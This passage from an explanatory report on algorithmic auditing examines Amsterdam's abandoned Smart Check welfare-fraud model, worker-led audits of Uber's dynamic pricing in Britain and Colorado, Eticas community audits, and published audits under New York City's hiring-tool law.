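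The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, points out that a model trained this way can learn caseworkers' old prejudices. The city also admitted that deciding which cases had been "investigation worthy" was partly subjective. The people it had investigated were also not typical applicants. More than half the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

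### An equal burden of wrongful investigation

The city wanted groups to bear an equal burden of wrongful investigation. It measured this with the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those who needed no investigation. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show how much the choice matters:

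| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on precision, meaning that flags on them were more often wrong. The city rejected that kind of measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The city's measure, the false positive share, is easier to calculate because an auditor needs to follow up only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others had nothing wrong with their applications. But the false positive share can be equal across groups while innocent people in one group still run a higher risk of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch needed no investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive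 share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, it would have met its standard, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the city's account describes welfare recipients as helping to choose the measure.

### Three approvals and a refusal

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council had up to 15 members, some of them benefit recipients and others from groups that represented recipients. Under the city government's regulation (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015), it could offer advice whether or not officials had asked for it.

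Staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, explaining its purpose, its data and the analysis of bias. Two more meetings followed. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to remove age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless concluded that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Openresearch.amsterdam records three objections:

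- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The council's letter called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That roughly fits the city's figures. If caseworkers flagged 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing, they found problems with fewer than 3.5% of people.

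The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that a good model would spare some honest applicants an investigation. This is a serious answer, but it depends on the model working, and in March 2022 nobody knew whether it would. Even a working model would not have addressed the complaint about democratic control.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He says there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that its members were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, partly supports his account. "We distrusted it from the start," she said, adding that everyone was against it. But people can be emotional and still have a good argument, and de Koning doesn't address proportionality.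 Fear of a scandal was also reasonable so soon after one had brought down the government. The city wanted advice on how to build the model. The council engaged with the details closely enough to get a variable removed, but it advised against building the model at all.

### The first test, and a test of the caseworkers

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year or so. Staff re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were wrong, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

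The city then measured the bias of its own caseworkers in the same way, which organisations seldom do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

That comparison showed the city that its caseworkers were biased too, so keeping them instead of the model would not be neutral. Lighthouse Reports judges, however, that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

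### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Lighthouse Reports does not list the weights, so the example here is invented. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western nationality, and that 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second are labelled worth investigating.

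| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, the two groups appear equally likely to deserve investigation, so proxies for nationality are less useful to the model. Nationality itself is still not an input when the model scores an application.

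The correction worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal testing the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications for scrutiny. De Koning, who joined after the correction, thought the result justified continuing.

The city had corrected only for nationality, though. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew, as expected given the conflict between measures.

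Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that the model might still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly on average. If the city fixed that, the model might discriminate against migrant women in certain postcodes. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for sex, age, citizenship and parenthood separately but not in combination, so it couldn't check whether he was right.

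### The live pilot

Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city said the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

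Sources give different dates for the pilot, between April and August 2023. In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to the Pulitzer Center, applicants with children also fared worse, but the city says its bias analysis did not look at parenthood.

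Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because problems were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags 60% of applications that need investigating and 20% of those that don't. Among 1,000 past investigations, half of them justified, it flags 300 correctly and 100 wrongly. Among 1,000 new applications, 70 of which need investigating, it flags 42 correctly and 186 wrongly. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

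The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting pushes a model towards flagging fewer non-Western people, so it may have overcorrected for nationality. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city made no correction for sex.

The higher rate for women may be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of 1.4 standard errors, which isn't significant. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for significance. Lighthouse Reports' methodology includes no significance test for this result, so the pilot is better evidence that the city had failed to show the model was fair than that the model was biased against women in particular.

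The city's evaluation was more favorable to the model. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reported improvement is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' account. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced them. If it did, any comparison is with different applicants at an earlier time.

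Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals behind its findings, so its version deserves more weight. But those totals came from the city. Its report *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented officials from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent them code to run on the real data. When the city ran the code, it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

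### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps 12 more months to refine the model, although he accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project later that month, and the elected council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

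The technical tests and the Participation Council had raised mostly different problems:

| Problem | Who raised it | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| Age as a sign of fraud | Participation Council | Removed it |
| Too much personal data for about 3% of cases | Participation Council | Used fewer variables and continued |
| No democratic control | Participation Council | Registered the model publicly and told the elected council shortly before the pilot |
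| Wrong flags for non-Western nationals | First test | Reweighted the training data |
| Wrong flags for men | First test | Made no correction |
| Caseworkers' wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals | Test of caseworkers | Promised a report, then postponed it several times |
| Wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals | Pilot | Ended the project |

The council had worried about discrimination in general, and van der Vliet was not surprised when some appeared in the pilot. But the council did not predict which groups the model would treat worse, and tests were needed to identify them. Testing could not determine how much intrusion is acceptable to find a small number of incorrect applications.

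### Did the process work?

There is a good case that Amsterdam acted responsibly. The city published the model's inputs, tested it before anyone could be harmed, compared it with its own staff and started small. When the results were bad, it gave up a project it had worked on for years. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Openresearch.amsterdam also credits citizens with a "crucial role" in Smart Check's development, and the model they saw in 2021 was different from the one the city tested on applicants.

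But the council's refusal was not binding. The city carried on for 20 months after receiving it and put nearly 1,600 people through a system that their representatives had rejected. Groot Wassink stopped because the city could not exclude discrimination. If the pilot had produced equal error rates, he would not have had that reason to stop, and the objections about personal data and democratic control would have remained as they were in 2022. The city eventually did what the council wanted, but this doesn't show that the council persuaded it.

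Both accounts are accurate, because they concern different decisions. The city did a fairly good job of examining whether the model was biased. But it never properly put the decision to have such a model to anyone outside the administration who could reject it. The Participation Council could only advise, and the elected council endorsed the outcome after the pilot was over.

This doesn't mean the Participation Council should have had a veto. Fifteen people spoke for about 35,000 recipients, some of whom might have preferred a model that spared them a needless home visit. Rejecting the model also left the caseworkers in place, with the bias the city had measured. For that reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet answers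 that the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory and had never asked the city to choose between that system and the model. She and other advocates wanted attention to the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the city's distrust of people. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council that January, before the elected council had finished considering Smart Check. The stated reason was an evaluation that found the council system was not working properly, and the decision doesn't mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) later barred the Participation Council's former members from appointment to its successor. The rule also applies to the successor's own former members, so it may simply be meant to bring in new people.

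In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and urged agencies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. Bodaar says Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

An audit can give weight to a refusal without letting a small panel decide for everyone. Before the first meeting, the organisation can commit to answering any refusal point by point in writing, and to having an accountable body vote on any trial before it is run on real people. In Amsterdam, that body would have been the elected council, which would have had the letter about the 3% before the pilot began.

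## Audits run by workers and advocates without the vendor's help

Amsterdam's Participation Council relied on the city for its figures about Smart Check. Other groups have gathered their own evidence about systems whose owners never agreed to an audit. Uber drivers in Britain used privacy law to obtain their pay records, drivers in Colorado shared records from their accounts, and a Spanish charity recruited people with Down syndrome to test an insurer's software.

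### Four ways to get evidence

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. British law gives the same right. A rejected job applicant could use this right to ask a retailer for her CV score. One score reveals little, but a union that collects hundreds can look for patterns. The records come from the company's own systems and may include scores that users never see.

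Companies don't always answer workers' requests fully. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, Brahim Ben Ali, a former Uber driver from near Lille, says the company refused his requests or met them only in part. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers who had trouble exercising their rights. CNIL's *UBER* (2024) reports that the Dutch regulator then fined the company €10 million.

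People can also donate records they already have, such as screenshots, or let a program collect them from their accounts. This avoids the wait for a reply to a legal request, but the auditor gets only what the accounts contain.

Paired tests apply the correspondence test to software. The union could send the retailer two CVs identical except for a career break. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum) distinguishes real people who follow a script from "sock puppets", or invented accounts.

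Reconstructing a system means building a model that predicts its decisions from collected records. PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that worked with Ben Ali's union, has tried to reconstruct Uber's system from drivers' data.

| Method | What it can establish | How the choice of volunteers can bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Access requests | What the company recorded about each person, and how results changed over time | People with a grievance are more likely to ask |
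| Donated records | Patterns across many accounts | People who fear retaliation stay away |
| Paired tests | Whether one characteristic changes the result | The effect may be larger or smaller for people unlike the testers |
| Reconstruction | Which recorded facts predict the result | The model may fail for places or people missing from the sample |

Paired tests give the best evidence of what causes a disparity. The other methods depend more on who volunteers. For example, a union can't calculate a selection rate if only rejected applicants send it their records.

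### How drivers shaped an audit of Uber

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced "dynamic pricing" in London. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so Uber's share, known as the take rate, varies. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking.

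In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues studied the change with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The non-profit made access requests for 258 drivers, whose records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and join before they could calculate anything.

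Over two years, two of the researchers regularly spent days in the organisation's office. They drew simple charts of the data and discussed them with 15 drivers. One chart showed hourly pay calculated in two ways. Uber counts working time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, while an employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job. Drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line", and the audit reports both figures.

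Drivers suspected that Uber took more than 25% of fares, that it offered less work to drivers who refused jobs, and that it had recruited so many drivers that everyone waited longer for work. The researchers turned these suspicions into measures of take rates, acceptance rates and waiting time.

The auditors chose not to use standard fairness measures because drivers' main complaint was about how Uber divided the fare between itself and them. Software that cut every driver's pay by a fifth would treat men and women equally, but the complaint would still be justified. The sample also had too few women for a comparison by sex (about ten, or 4% of the drivers), so the audit can't show whether dynamic pricing is worse for women.

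### What the pay records show

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of a fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of a fare | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

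Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14% with waiting time included and by 3% without it. The ratio of the two pay figures suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, which Uber does not count as working time. This estimate is rough. The study also measured waiting time directly and found that it rose by more than an hour a week, which may indicate a smaller change.

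Uber said that its average share had remained stable, and the mean supports it. These five invented trips show how drivers could still have reason to complain:

| Fare | Driver's pay | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|
| £8 | £8.40 | −5% |
| £10 | £7.10 | 29% |
| £12 | £8.52 | 29% |
| £20 | £13.40 | 33% |
| £40 | £24.40 | 39% |

Uber takes a larger share of expensive trips, so it keeps 31% of all the money even though its mean share is 25% and its median share is 29%. Binns and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Uber's income per driver hour on trips, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Dynamic pricing probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the earlier period, January 2020 to February 2022, included the pandemic and a year in which Uber took only 20%.

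Binns told the University of Oxford (2025) that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers grouped trips by Uber's share of the fare, which is high by definition when the driver's pay is low relative to the fare. Grouping the trips by fare would have tested the claim directly.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Average hourly earnings across the 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one across all drivers. In pounds it is smaller, perhaps because only the overall figures are adjusted for inflation.

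The researchers also tested drivers' complaint that pay had become unpredictable. They trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' old knowledge may no longer help them. Their other results don't fit this conclusion well, because a model trained on 2019, long before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 for 2024. Some of the failed predictions may instead reflect changes in how Uber recorded its data.

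### Uber's reply and the problem of volunteers

Uber responded, "We do not recognise the figures in this report," according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said that UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before, and that each driver receives a weekly breakdown of what Uber took. That total is about £10,000 for each of roughly 100,000 drivers, but their hourly pay depends on how long they worked. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. A weekly average also doesn't show the variation between trips that drivers had complained about.

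A better objection is that the drivers were volunteers. Suppose half of all Uber drivers lost money from dynamic pricing and half gained, and those who lost were four times as likely to share their data. About 80% of the volunteers would then be worse off, close to the 82% in the study. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that people who joined the scheme may have had more problems with Uber. The sample resembled other drivers in sex and was somewhat younger, but this comparison doesn't measure grievances.

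The take rates are probably more reliable, because drivers couldn't see Uber's share when they accepted a trip. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers.

### FairFare in Colorado

In 2023 a Colorado union failed to get a bill on ride-hailing transparency through the state legislature. Some organisers thought lawmakers had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 months of work with the union to produce the union's own data.

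Organisers were first interested in misleading bonus offers, but to record one, a driver would have had to take a screenshot within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The organisers chose the take rate (the platform's share of each fare) instead, and the researchers suggested putting a flyer in each car asking passengers to scan a code and enter their fare. Drivers pointed out that a passenger who complained could get them removed from the app, and their advice kept the audit from causing them to lose work.

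The final tool, FairFare, uses Argyle, a service that retrieves pay data from workers' accounts. After a driver consents and links an Uber account, the tool collects data on past and future trips, including the passenger's price, Uber's fee and the driver's pay. It asks the driver to guess Uber's share before showing the actual figure. To check the data, one researcher drove and another rode as a passenger. Argyle's figures matched what both saw in the app.

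The union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied records of 76,625 rides from January 2017 to November 2024. FairFare calculates Uber's share by dividing its fee by the price the passenger paid, excluding the tip. The average share was 30%, with a peak of about 44% around 2021–2022 and a fall to about 24% in 2024. Drivers who answered the survey guessed 55% on average. The actual figure for them was 33%, which was lower than they guessed but higher than the 21% they considered fair.

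FairFare's average for Uber's share is probably too high, because the researchers removed rides on which Uber lost money. In the five invented trips above, dropping the first raises Uber's mean share from 25% to 32.5%. The researchers also report that Uber took a larger share when high demand raised prices, since its most common share was 39% on those rides and 27% on others. The averages were much closer, at 31% for those rides and 30% for all rides.

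Organisers used the reports to prepare for negotiations over Senate Bill 24-75, which the governor signed in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required companies to show drivers after each trip what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It sets no limit on the company's share and no minimum pay.

Calacci and colleagues can't trace any particular wording in the law to their data. Their evidence of the data's influence comes from one 45-minute interview with two organisers, who expected to keep working with the researchers. The organisers especially valued examples of rides on which Uber took 80% or more. Averages were less useful in a campaign, and when the data did not support drivers' stories, organisers looked for other data that did.

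### Community groups as partners

Researchers worked with community groups in Seattle to make the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for activists and advocates who want to audit technology. Drawing on the project, Katell (2020) concludes in *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity* that many useful responses to harmful algorithms are not technical, and that community groups benefit most from materials written for their own area. Katell also argues that calling a harm "bias" suggests more accurate data would solve it, which can distract people from asking whether to use the technology at all.

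The last lesson fits the Participation Council's objection in Amsterdam. The toolkit's own designers drew these lessons from one project, so the lessons are more useful as advice than as evidence that the toolkit works. The Uber researchers followed some of that advice by starting with what organisers were already doing and what resources they had.

The Eticas Foundation, whose founder also wrote the Barcelona Activa audit, runs what it calls community-led audits. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that tools for lay auditors leave individuals to investigate a system and build a case on their own. Eticas instead pairs its auditors with an organisation the community already trusts. Together they choose a system, study its setting, identify the people it affects, check what evidence they can legally obtain, form alliances and design the method. They then collect and analyse the data and make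 recommendations. Eticas advises deciding at the start what the audit should lead to, such as a lawsuit or a campaign, so that it produces the evidence needed for that purpose.

In Catalonia, Eticas examined RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, found people to interview and helped interview them. The prisoners knew less about the system than anyone else, and prison staff did not feel able to contradict its ratings. Eticas also tested RisCanvi's predictions, but had to use substitute data because so little was public.

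Another audit examined Azul, Zurich Insurance's tool for pricing life insurance in Spain. Azul scans a customer's face to estimate their age, weight relative to height and smoking status, then sets a price. Cedown Jerez, a Down syndrome organisation, recruited the people who donated data for the tests.

In January 2025 Eticas was still studying whether ride-hailing apps offer worse prices or service near Roma settlements in Spain. Official maps leave out many of these settlements, so the Roma organisation Fundación Secretariado Gitano supplied its own location data. This is one of the clearer cases for involving advocates, because the auditors could not have designed the test without that data. But "community-led" may overstate the community's role in these three audits, since established organisations were the main partners and the people affected mostly contributed interviews or data.

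### Independence, access and power

Outsiders can ask questions that a vendor would exclude. The auditors of pymetrics agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule. Binns and colleagues, however, were free to count the hours Uber drivers spend waiting, and Uber had no control over what they published.

These auditors are independent of the vendor but have ties to the workers' campaign. Binns and colleagues wanted their work to support existing efforts for worker justice, and one of FairFare's researchers worked part-time as an organiser for the partner union. Campaigners may also overstate the results. According to TaxiPoint, Worker Info Exchange estimated that drivers nationally lost $1.6 billion in pay in one year because Uber's commission rose worldwide from 20% to 30%. In the UK audit, however, Uber's share started at 25% and its mean did not change. Binns and colleagues published their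 code and data, so critics, including Uber, can check the calculations.

Working without the vendor seriously limits the data auditors can get. Bommasani and colleagues received millions of application records from pymetrics, while Worker Info Exchange obtained data from about one in 400 UK Uber drivers. With 114 drivers, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points on the share who were worse off. More volunteers would shrink that margin but wouldn't necessarily remove the bias from relying on volunteers.

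Uber's cooperation could also have settled questions about the data. The field for the passenger's fare changed meaning in February 2022, so the researchers have no take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. They also couldn't confirm that Uber punishes drivers for refusing jobs. Drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more jobs, but that could simply mean they spent less time waiting. Someone with access to the software could check whether it uses acceptance rates.

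A cooperating vendor can repair its product as soon as it accepts a finding, as HireVue did with short answers. Outsiders usually have to persuade a legislature, court or regulator to act, which can take years. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a case that began in 2020, when a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about the drivers. According to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026), the case concerned account suspensions, not pay, and Uber plans to challenge the fine.

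The pay dispute has also reached a court in Amsterdam, where Worker Info Exchange International filed a claim against Uber in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries. It seeks compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that the consultancy Oxera estimated that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. The claimant commissioned that estimate, so Uber will probably contest it. Unlike the Oxford researchers, the court can order changes to the pay system.

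An outside audit can also lead to one with the vendor's help. If the retailer's applicants pooled their CV scores and found that carers scored lower, their union would have a specific reason to ask for access to the software. An auditor with that access could then find out whether the career break itself lowered the carers' scores.

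## Publishing the results, checking the fixes and meeting the law

If an auditor confirms that the retailer's CV software marks carers down for career breaks, the retailer will probably promise to fix it. Most of the rejected carers will never meet the auditor, so they can judge that promise only by what the retailer publishes. New York City's audit law requires companies to publish much less detail than these carers would need. Neither that law nor the EU AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment requires a company to consult them.

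### What a report should contain

An outsider needs enough information to repeat the main calculations and to see what the participants changed. The retailer's report might include these entries:

| Part of the report | What it should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use audited | Software version, job, dates, pass mark and who acts on the scores | Version 4.2, shop assistants, January to June, top 45% go to a recruiter |
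| People consulted | Who they were, what they raised, what changed as a result and which suggestions the auditor rejected | Eight carers objected to counting only "unbroken" experience, so the auditor also tested total experience |
| Measures | Each measure, when the parties chose it and the counts behind every rate | 80 of 200 carers and 400 of 800 other applicants passed |
| Missing data | How many people the figures leave out, and how far they could change the result | 150 applicants did not say whether they had been carers |
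| Repairs | Who must do what by when, and results before and after | The vendor stops scoring gaps by 1 March, and the auditor retests in April |

The report should also identify who chose and paid the auditor, because calling an auditor "external" doesn't make this clear. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for auditors who have no contract with the company, so it counts a consultancy hired by a vendor as an internal auditor.

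Readers can catch mistakes in selection rates when an audit also publishes the counts behind them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined 116 hiring-tool audits that companies published under New York City's law. In some of them, a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and passes in the same table.

Gerchick and colleagues also show how to report missing data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If x is the number of such applicants, the women's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

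women who passed / (women who applied + x) ≤ rate ≤ (women who passed + x) / (women who applied + x)

Both limits assume that all 40 were women. The lower limit, 45/140 or 32%, assumes that they all failed, and the upper limit, 85/140 or 61%, assumes that they all passed. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.64 to 1.21.

The auditor can narrow this range by checking the software's records for how many of the 40 passed. If 18 did, at most 22 women can be missing from the count of failures and at most 18 from the count of passes. If the men's rate is again 50%, the ratio then lies between 0.74 and 1.07. The report should say that this range is still too wide to show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

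### Checking a repair

The auditor should test a fix twice. In the first test, the auditor runs the old and new versions of the software on the same stored applications. Suppose the old version passes 80 of 200 carers and 400 of 800 other applicants, and the new one passes 96 carers and still 400 others. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and because the applicants are identical, only the software can have caused the change.

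The second test uses new applicants, because a fix that works on old records may fail in use, as Amsterdam's reweighting did. Both tests should include groups the fix was not meant to help, in case it harms them.

If the second test needs about 380 carers to detect a gap reliably and 20 apply each month, it will take 19 months. The vendor may be able to shorten this by pooling results from other shops that use the same version and a similar pass mark.

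Neither test helps the 120 carers whom the old version rejected. Their complaint led to the audit, but a repair plan that covers only future applicants would leave them out. The new version would pass at least 16 of them, so the retailer could ask a recruiter to read their applications again.

Someone other than the vendor should do the checking, which did not happen when ORCAA took HireVue's word for its repairs.

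### Signs that an audit was for show

These are reasons for suspicion:

- The report names a product but not the job, the version or the pass mark.
- It lists the people consulted but no decision that they changed.
- The company chose the measure after seeing the results.
- The auditor used invented applicants when real records existed.
- The conclusion covers more than the auditor tested.
- The only evidence of a repair is the vendor's statement.
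- The company could decide whether to publish once it knew the findings.

Gerchick and colleagues found several of these faults. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. A third case involved an auditor that gave tools a pass or a fail, and the researchers could not find any fail it had published.

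A single sign isn't proof, because a new product has no real applicants yet, and a small charity may have consulted people carefully but kept poor notes. Several signs together would give a union good reason to ask for the full report before it lends its name to the audit.

### New York City's required calculation

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used.

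For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median score for the whole sample, and uses it to calculate the impact ratios.

Employers seldom use the median as their pass mark, so this calculation can miss a large gap. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the top 20:

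| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Reached an interview | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The employer would publish the first ratio and need not publish the second.

The auditor may leave out ratios for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. The law does not cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

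### What employers published

Soon after the law took effect, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this result as fewer than 5% of "covered employers" publishing an audit. But that percentage is a share of all 391 employers, and nobody knows how many of them the law covered.

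The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, and two employers could use the same software but only one need an audit. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may have no such tool, think its tool is exempt, have broken the law, or have posted the audit where the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has complied.

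Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit over a bad result could cost much more. This may be why the published results look so good. In the 13 distinct reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios. For example, if each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, an audit with 20 ratios has about a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

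The reports were often too vague to use:

| What Gerchick and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Sex or race of every applicant | Some missing in 83% of audits |
| Job that the tool screened for | Not identifiable in 62% |
| Date of first use, which the law requires | Not identifiable in 86% |
| Real or invented data | 75% of reports used real records, 16% test data and 9% did not make it clear |

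When the researchers applied their limits for missing data and assumed the worst for each group in turn, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others. The lower figure is more realistic, but it still leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

The law allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but some audits used test data that could not be used to tell how a tool treats people. One used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

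Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical results, probably because they drew on the same analysis of pooled data. An applicant to one of these companies can't tell how much of the audit concerns that company's own hiring.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the city, which would keep old and new versions in one public place in a format that software can read. They also want auditors to test at the pass marks employers use, cover more groups, estimate the effect of missing data, and explain how the company acts on the results. These changes would help outsiders compare tools, but none would require an employer to ask applicants what to test.

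### Enforcement by complaint

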